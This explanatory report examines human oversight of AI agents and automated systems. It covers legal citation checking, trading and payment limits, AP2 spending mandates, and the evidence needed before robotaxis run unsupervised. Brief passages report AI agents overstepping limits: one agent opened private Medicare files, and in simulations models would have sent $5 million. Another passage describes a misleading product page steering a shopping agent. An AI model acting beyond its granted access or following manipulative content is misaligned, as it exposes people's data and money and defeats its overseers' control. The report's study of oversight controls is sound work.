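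In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company didn't learn of it until August. This kind of mistake is hard to notice because opening a file doesn't change it, so nothing breaks and no user complains. By the time somebody reads the records of the agent's activity, the private information has already been exposed, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

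Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards therefore works better for deleted data than for disclosed data, provided that a backup exists. To protect private data, a company has to rely mainly on limiting what the agent can access and on automatic alerts when it accesses something unexpected. The company can test those alerts by putting a harmless file outside the agent's permitted area, having an agent open it, and timing how long it takes someone to respond.

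## How should lawyers check work done by AI agents?

A lawyer can't test an agent's brief before the judge reads it, the way a programmer can test an agent's code by running it. She has to look up the brief's sources, read them and think about how the other side will reply. Court rulings on citations to invented decisions are the best public record of lawyers skipping or mishandling these checks.

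### What legal agents can do

Lawyers in 2026 use agents to research points of law, review documents, draft contracts and prepare court filings. The most detailed independent evidence covers legal research. In *Legal Research Bench*, a study for the AI evaluation company Vals AI, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and listed everything a correct answer had to contain. The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions.

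The best agent gave a completely correct answer with valid sources to 42.9% of the questions. Its answers earned 85.4% of the available marks on average, so many of its failures were nearly right. Even in a nearly right answer, a single missed exception can reverse the advice.

Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026 the top score on the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), was 55.8%, though this covered a smaller set of the questions. Average scores across all the models ranged from 48.8% in health law to 15.9% in family law, so a firm can learn little about an agent's family-law research from its overall score.

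Agents finish even fewer jobs correctly when they have to produce legal documents from a client's files. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests agents on 120 unpublished tasks of this kind. Harvey, which sells legal AI, wrote the tasks, but Vals ran the models itself. The best agent met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27.1% of the tasks. Small failures add up, so an agent that meets each of a task's 35 requirements 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27).

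The model that scored highest on the research questions completed 17.5% of Harvey's tasks, so firms need to test an agent on the kind of work they plan to give it.

### The lawyer who answers for the work

Law firms had a system for delegated work long before AI. A junior lawyer or a paralegal does the research and drafting, and a named lawyer signs the result and is responsible for it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which US states adapt into their own rules, supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that juniors and non-lawyer assistants meet professional standards. In federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it.

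Partners rarely repeat all of a junior lawyer's research. They know how careful the junior is, can ask how she found a case, and can assume that she didn't make it up. They have much less basis for trusting research by an agent, because the cases an agent invents look as polished as the real ones.

The association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, competence requires lawyers to understand what the tool they use can and can't do, but not to become AI experts. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff are trained and follow the policies. Before filing anything, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. For other work, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion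 is advisory, and it leaves firms to decide who does each check.

Some newer rules are more specific. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The council decided against making lawyers declare their use of AI in written arguments. It recommended instead that court rules require a specific legal professional to take responsibility for each document, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The courts have not yet adopted these proposals.

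In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a British tax tribunal imposed stricter rules after AI use led to inaccurate case summaries. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* reports that the tribunal told the appellant to attach the full judgment for every case cited, quote directly from the judgments and state that someone had checked each reference. Attaching the judgments is probably the most useful requirement, because somebody has to find each one and the other side can then check it in minutes.

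### Invented citations

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the lawyers, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has since built a database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

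The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI tools explain most of the decline. The decline may shrink as older rulings reach him. But Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian count rose from 104 decisions in all of 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026. Neither count can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

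People without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases of AI hallucinations in court filings analysed by the company LawDistrict, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked only at lawyers and found that 90% of the firms in 114 US cases had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half had only one. Small practices are common, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless, but a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to catch her mistakes.

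The problem also occurs with specialist products. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from the legal publisher Westlaw.

### Where the checks broke down

Some lawyers have filed false material despite their firm's checking rule or a checking procedure of their own. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. The firm's policy required any lawyer who used AI to review the output "meticulously". Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how the partner drafted text with ChatGPT, didn't verify it, and knew that other partners would review the brief. The lead lawyer reviewed it but didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. Opposing lawyers first noticed a case that didn't exist, then found 14 places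 where cited decisions didn't support the brief's claims.

The check failed when the drafter handed the brief to the lead lawyer. The policy required the drafter to check, but apparently nobody had to confirm that she had done so before the firm filed the brief. A simple remedy would have been a list of the citations, each with the name of the person who had opened and read it.

A Louisiana case shows why lawyers should check the final version of a filing, not only an earlier draft. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them. He then filed the new version without reviewing it. A judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them, and in May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn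 AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer in a trademark case who ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. A language model that reviews a brief from memory can accept an invented case for the same reason that another model invented it. Searching a database of real decisions avoids this problem.

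Requiring lawyers to certify that they have checked an AI's work doesn't guarantee that they have. In 2026, another New York lawyer told a court that she manually compared citations with legal databases. The judge called this "obviously false" for the briefs in question, because any manual check would have exposed the fake citations, and fined her $2,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

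### Existence, support and omission

Software can check whether a cited case exists by looking up its name, court and page number, and can search the decision for any words the brief quotes. Checking whether the decision supports the brief's claim requires reading it, since a judge may have described an argument only to reject it. Judging whether the whole argument is sound, and whether it leaves out something important, requires a lawyer who knows the field.

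LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Software could in principle catch the first two groups, which make up nearly three-quarters of the total. But the analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easy for an opponent to expose, so misdescribed cases probably make up a larger share of all errors than of the documented ones. The analysis also has no category for omissions.

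Omissions are the hardest mistakes to catch because a brief can leave out an exception to a legal rule even when every sentence is true and every citation is real. Reviewers will notice the gap only if they already know about the exception or look for it. A confidently worded draft also invites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, so it helps if reviewers list the points the brief should cover before they read it.

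The research test suggests that missing content is a much bigger problem than bad sources. Across the 13 models, Drozdov and colleagues found that answers lacked at least one of the most important elements on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% of answers contained everything required but failed because of a bad source. These made up about 6% of all failures, so a lawyer who checks only the citations would pass most of the failing answers.

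The test also shows why a full check takes a long time. Attorneys spent about four hours on each question, writing it, answering it, collecting sources and listing what an answer needed. Without such a list, a lawyer must redo much of the research to be sure an agent has missed nothing, and may save no time by using the agent.

Once the list exists, checking work against it takes little effort. The language model's grades matched those of the majority of a panel of attorneys on 87.4% of the listed items, while agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%. A firm that drafts hundreds of similar leases could write one careful list and have software apply it to every draft. This works less well for a court brief, because each dispute has its own facts.

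### A brief with 30 citations

One of Vals AI's public sample questions concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers, which a finance firm then bought and leased to it. The cooling units failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulage company stopped paying rent. Under Virginia law, a business customer in this kind of lease must keep paying once it has accepted the goods, even if they turn out to be faulty.

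Suppose the finance firm sues for the rent, and an agent writes its brief with 30 citations. The table shows one way to divide the checking. The times and errors in it are invented.

| Check | Who does it | Time | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each source exist and contain the words quoted? | Software that searches a database of decisions | 15 minutes | An invented case |
| Does each source support the claim? | A junior lawyer, by reading | 5 hours | A case about a consumer lease, to which the rule doesn't apply |
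| Is the argument sound and complete? | A senior lawyer who knows leasing law | 3 hours | No argument that the haulier had accepted the trailers |

The junior lawyer should read all 30 sources. If one is misleading and she reads only ten at random, she has a one in three chance of picking it. The federal appeals court that covers New York has also held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

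A clean result from the software leaves a lot of risk. If the agent misdescribes 5% of the sources it cites, the chance that a brief with 30 real sources misdescribes at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

If the junior lawyer catches 90% of the misdescribed sources, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 14%.

The senior lawyer finds the most serious problem in this brief, which is that it never addresses whether the haulier accepted the trailers. The finance firm's claim depends on that acceptance, and checking the 30 citations would not reveal the omission.

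The checks take eight and a quarter hours in total. If the firm would have needed 14 hours to write the brief by hand, the agent has saved less than six. If the senior lawyer didn't know the field and needed nine hours to research it, the agent would have saved nothing.

At $250 an hour, the junior lawyer's reading costs $1,250, which is more than the fine in Louisiana. Small fines are therefore a weak incentive to check, although a lawyer who files false citations also risks her reputation and her client's case.

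A lawyer's approval matters most just before the firm files a brief, because until then the firm can correct mistakes privately. After filing, the lawyer has vouched for the brief, and the court and the other side start spending time on it. One careful review before filing can also catch mistakes from the agent's research, drafting and editing, so nobody has to approve every search.

For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to file anything. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his electronic filing account to file papers he hadn't reviewed. The court held that he couldn't delegate his duties in this way. A firm could give the filing password only to the lawyer who signs. It could also have its software send back any passage that changes after the review for another check, which would have helped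 in Louisiana.

The reviewer also needs to receive the brief early enough to check it. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received, at the last minute, a brief containing false authorities. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the judge found all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. If checking takes eight hours, a firm should set its own deadline at least a day or two before the court's.

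### When a lighter check is enough

Checking all AI work as thoroughly as a court filing would be wasteful. Lawyers make mistakes too, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test in which three legal research products and ChatGPT outscored lawyers who used traditional methods. The test covered only 200 US questions and, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, did not include the market-leading products. The result is still a reason to ask whether a second lawyer would have checked the same work if a person had done it.

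Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases of invented citations, "all things considered". Heavy checking also makes legal work more expensive, and some clients who can't afford it will go without a lawyer.

Formal Opinion 512 gives an example in which a lawyer who has compared an AI tool's summaries with a sample of the contracts, and found them accurate, doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. Sampling makes sense when the documents are alike and someone can correct a mistake later. It would be risky if one unusual contract could ruin the deal, because the sample may not include it. The lawyer should read the most valuable contracts herself and use the sample to judge the summaries of the others.

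Lawyers can also check internal research less thoroughly. If a partner only wants to know whether a claim is worth investigating, she can have software check the sources and then read the two or three most important decisions herself. She should do the full check if any of that research later goes into a brief or final advice to a client.

People who represent themselves often have nobody to do the reading or judge the argument. Courts could at least run the software check on every filing as it arrives and tell the sender which cases the software couldn't find. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee warns against treating such tools as an easy technical fix but accepts that they may help with obvious fabrications. A warning before the judge reads the filing would let a person who trusted a chatbot remove an invented case.

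## How do financial firms keep automated decisions within limits?

Trading software can send hundreds of orders in the time it takes a person to read one, so nobody can approve each order, and someone watching a screen will be too late to stop the first few thousand. People at financial firms therefore set limits in advance on how much the software may buy, sell or pay, and use other software to block anything beyond those limits. When the software reaches a limit, people investigate and decide whether it may start again.

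### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to buy and sell billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traces what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

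In July 2012 Knight wrote new code, meant to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the order setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installing it on eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On that server, the setting would still start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

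Knight's staff had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Between about 8:01 and the opening, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. An hour and a half would probably have been enough to find the server or disconnect it.

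After the market opened, the faulty code processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each of them. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but reaching it didn't stop the trading. At its average rate for the morning, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

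Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, even if nobody yet knew the cause.

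### Four controls and who operates them

Financial firms and exchanges use several controls that differ in speed and in how much they depend on a person.

| Control | Who or what acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's software blocks an order | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Kill function | A person decides, and software cancels waiting orders | At once after the decision, which may take minutes |
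| Circuit breaker | The exchange's software pauses trading for everyone | Seconds after a large price move |
| Two-person payment approval | A second person releases the payment | Minutes to days, while the payment waits |

In the United States, brokers need pre-trade limits under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate others. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

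The rule already applied to Knight when SMARS failed. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, checked that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. It hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. SMARS had a cap on prices, but it didn't cover orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

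A limit on the size of each order wouldn't have helped much either, because Knight's average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight needed an automatic limit on its total position, or software that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's rules for trading algorithms are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle suits a failure like Knight's because it can stop a runaway program even if nobody knows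 what is wrong.

Limits also block some legitimate orders, and a trader in a hurry may want to switch them off. Under the EU regulation, a firm can release a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

The regulation's kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to cancel them, though the firm doesn't need a single button. To help people decide in time, the firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. If a trader then took 55 seconds to understand the alert and act, a program trading at Knight's average rate would have made almost 90,000 trades in the minute since the event.

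A kill function can't undo completed trades. The firm must also shut down the algorithm, which may otherwise send new orders. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges have their own kill function for when a firm can't cancel its orders or has filled the order book with erroneous duplicates.

To protect the whole market, US exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Individual stocks have price bands, which for most large companies are 5% above and below the recent average price. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

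A pause gives people at every firm time to work out what is happening, but circuit breakers respond to prices, not to how much one firm has at risk. The US price bands took effect in 2013, after Knight's failure. Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 of its 154 stocks, so a halt triggered by a 10% move would probably have let it keep trading most of the others.

Payments can usually wait, so firms can have a person approve them. One employee enters the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and another compares them with the invoice and releases the money. The payment software blocks the same login from doing both. This makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and gives the firm a second chance to catch mistakes.

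A second person's approval is a much weaker check if both people misunderstand the same thing. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three people had to approve the payment, and all three wrongly believed that the settings they had chosen would keep the loan principal inside the bank. Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million. After two years of litigation, a court ruled that the lenders who had kept the money weren't entitled to it.

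Companies can apply the same separation of duties to software changes. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's failure. When an AI agent prepares payments, a company should not also let it change suppliers' bank details or approve its own work. A second agent built on the same model could accept the same forged invoice, so it is a poor substitute for an independent approver.

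### What AI agents do in finance

In 2026, AI agents in finance were moving from trials into early use. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Greg Ruppert for the US broker regulator FINRA, described the agents its member firms were beginning to explore. Some agents talk to customers or write software, and others investigate possible fraud or review alerts about suspicious trading. Process automation agents run business workflows, which could include accounting tasks such as matching invoices to orders. Trade execution agents analyse the market, form strategies and place trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

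Ruppert doesn't report how many firms use each type or how often the agents make mistakes. Most firms' experience is still with simpler tools, since FINRA's members most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents during 2026 that can work alone for hours, but its chief analytics officer said agents that run for longer weren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns. By about September, many brokers had announced new AI tools for staff and customers, some built on agents, according to National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*.

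Independent tests of agents in live financial work are scarce, so the best evidence comes from simulations. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, only a low account balance stopped three models from sending $5 million. A company can set a similar spending limit by giving a payment agent access only to a separate account with a small balance.

Limits on money are less useful in credit and financial advice. If an agent wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, the bank loses little and the decision doesn't reach any spending limit, but the applicant may lose the house they wanted to buy. An unsuitable pension recommendation may involve an ordinary amount of money and cause harm that nobody notices for 20 years. Firms that use agents for this work need people to review a sample of decisions, including refusals, and customers need a way to have a person reconsider their case.

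### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to agents and added guidance. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, warns that agents may exceed their authority or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be involved, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents.

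The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together the world's markets regulators, has published a toolkit for supervising AI. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, the toolkit sorts systems by how much a person is involved. Some can't act on their own output, some need prior approval, some are monitored by a person who can veto their actions, and some act without a person. Supervisors should also consider whether a person would detect and fix a problem before it caused harm. This matters more than a system's category, because people at Knight were watching and still couldn't stop the losses in time.

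The most specific advice on agents comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards. In draft guidance in June, the FSB proposed that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, GMA Network reported. It also warned that staff might not notice an agent straying from the firm's intentions, or might be unable to intervene quickly.

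The final version, published on 15 October 2026, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some merit because firms already know how to limit a new employee's access and assign a manager, but a manager can usually expect an employee who handled payments sensibly on Monday to do so on Tuesday. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Firms should therefore review an agent's limits whenever they change what it can use.

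The FSB's guidance isn't binding, and firms choose their own thresholds. A bank could follow it and still set the threshold so high that nobody reviews a payment, or so low that reviewers develop approval fatigue.

### Signed spending mandates

When an agent shops for a customer, the shop and the bank need to know what she has allowed it to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google launched in 2025, provides this information through mandates, which are signed digital records of permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how they work.

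Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a printer by Friday for no more than $200. If she is there to approve the purchase, she sees the exact basket and signs for it. Otherwise, the agent writes the conditions, and she reads and signs them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model. The signed conditions, called a mandate, contain the agent's digital key, which ties the mandate to that agent. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

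When the agent finds a printer, the shop signs a record of the basket and the agent signs a mandate for that purchase. The shop then checks that the basket is the one it offered and that it meets the customer's conditions. A $210 printer would not meet them, so the sale would fail. The company that holds the customer's payment details makes a similar check before releasing them, and the payment processor confirms that the details are for this purchase. Ordinary code must carry out all these checks at the time of sale, so the agent can't get past them with a persuasive message.

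But the agent could buy a $195 printer that doesn't work with the customer's computer. Every check would pass, because the mandate is valid and the price is within the limit. The customer could have added a condition about compatibility, but she would have had to think of it beforehand, and the shop would need a way to test it. The same problem arises if a misleading product page persuades the agent to buy the worst of ten printers under $200.

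The agent also drafts the conditions, so if it has misunderstood the request, the customer has to notice before signing. Approval fatigue makes customers less likely to notice. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to use one mandate for several purchases. But the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies checking the mandates need to keep their own record of which ones an agent has used.

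If the customer complains about the printer, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what she authorised and what each company saw. This evidence would help her if the agent broke her conditions, but it could help the shop if the agent kept to them. AP2 doesn't specify how companies should use the evidence to settle disputes or how long they must keep it, and it doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Working groups at FIDO, an industry association best known for login standards, are continuing to develop the protocol, according to AP2.

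### When limits aren't enough

An agent can lose a lot of money without reaching a limit. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments a month, each below the $2,000 that would require approval, and overpays 2% of them by $40. The company loses $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. A cap on total spending won't reveal the problem because the overpayments are tiny compared with the legitimate payments.

Comparing the company's accounts with its bank statement won't reveal it either, because the agent recorded the same wrong amounts that it paid. Someone has to compare the payments with an independent record, such as the original orders. A random sample of 150 payments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the overpayments, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

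Limits that protect each company separately can still allow a large combined loss. For example, 1,000 companies might use the same payment agent, each with a daily limit of $5,000 and a one in 1,000 chance per day of losing the full amount to fraud. If the frauds are unrelated, about one company a day loses $5,000. If they all depend on the same weakness in the agent, all 1,000 companies lose $5,000 on the same day about once every three years, for a total of $5 million. The average loss is the same, but the bank has a much harder job tracing and recovering the payments when the frauds happen together, as remote staff do when a whole fleet of driverless cars needs help at once.

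The FSB's June draft raised a similar concern about markets, The Asian Banker reports: if financial institutions rely on the same few models, data sources and providers, they may behave alike and make a downturn worse. Each firm's agent could stay within its own trading limits while all of them sold the same shares. Among the controls used in trading, only circuit breakers respond directly to the combined effect of their trades, and they act after prices have moved. A regulator could look for the danger earlier by asking firms which models their agents use and testing those models on the same simulated crisis.

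Stopping the software can also leave a firm with a dangerous position. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had more than $6.6 billion of unwanted positions, and a 1% price move against all of them would have cost it another $66 million. Closing them all at once could have pushed prices further against it, while waiting left it exposed to further market moves. To reach a safe fallback, a trading firm therefore has to stop the software and have someone decide how to reduce the positions that remain.

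If an AI agent stops halfway through a payroll, some staff don't get paid, and if someone restarts it from the beginning, others may get paid twice. The agent needs to record each completed payment so that a person can safely finish the job.

The EU regulation requires trading firms to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market. They must test these arrangements every year. They must also test their trading systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This test could expose a monitoring screen that falls behind when trading is heavy, as Knight's did.

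## How much evidence justifies less supervision?

A company that wants to remove a human supervisor needs to know how often its machine would cause harm without one. It can't fully determine this from its records, because the supervisor has been preventing some of the harm. Car companies deal with this by removing supervision in stages and collecting evidence at each one before going further.

### From the driver's seat to remote help

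A company testing a robotaxi usually starts with a safety driver at the wheel, who can brake or steer within a second or two if she is paying attention. The company may then move her to another seat, where she can watch the road and stop the car but can't drive it normally. Later it may replace her with a second car that follows the first. The people in that car can help after a breakdown but can do little about a collision that develops in two seconds. In the end only remote staff are left, and they mostly give guidance to cars that have already stopped. This sequence removes protection against sudden failures first, so the company needs its strongest evidence before it moves the driver out of the driver's seat.

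Waymo took years to reduce human supervision of its cars. It began as a Google project in 2009, and in 2017 it started testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, at first with an employee in the back. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It passed a million driverless miles in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and 271 million by June 2026. Throughout the expansion, it also ran other cars with human supervisors.

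Tesla moved faster, launching its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat and testing cars without one that December. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers with no employee on board, but only in a few cars (Geo News, *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*). Observers saw a second car following, though nobody had officially confirmed its purpose (BGR, *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*). By August, none of 170 Austin rides in a crowdsourced record had a monitor (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

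Tesla reached its first million miles in about seven months, while Waymo took more than two years after opening its service. But a million miles is too few to show much about serious crashes.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an AI agent has made n payments without a mistake. If each payment has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

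(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To show that an agent gets fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 wrong, a company would need 30,000 payments in a row without a mistake.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts the 2024 rate at 1.20, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

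A machine has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of making 30,000 clean payments. If its rate is ten times lower, it will still fail about a quarter of the time. After a single mistake, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the company needs 47,000 payments instead of 30,000.

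If Tesla's cars had driven their million miles without injuring anyone, the upper bound on their rate would be three injury crashes per million miles, about twice the rate for human drivers in Austin. Waymo has driven far enough to pass the test for deaths only if there were none. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver caused a fatal crash that also hit an empty, stationary Waymo. If that death counts, the upper bound is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national rate. Leaving it out would be unfair to human drivers, because their figure includes deaths in crashes that other drivers caused. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that nobody yet has enough data to know anything about fatalities.

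The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial tests the same machine in the same conditions. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and gets a new version of the agent every month, a month without errors gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 3,300 on that version's error rate. Earlier payments still provide some evidence if the update was small, but the record alone can't show how much.

The conditions a system operates in also change. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove more in busy areas, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so its driverless miles from those years provide no evidence about closed freeway lanes, which were one reason for its recall in November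 2026.

Trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 30,000 payments go to 30 suppliers, and the agent either reads all of a supplier's invoices correctly or misreads them all. The company has then run only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000. A payment also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a mistake. If the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, the company needs about 43,000 payments that look clean to support the 1 in 10,000 bound.

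### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare after far fewer miles. Waymo's own staff wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers.

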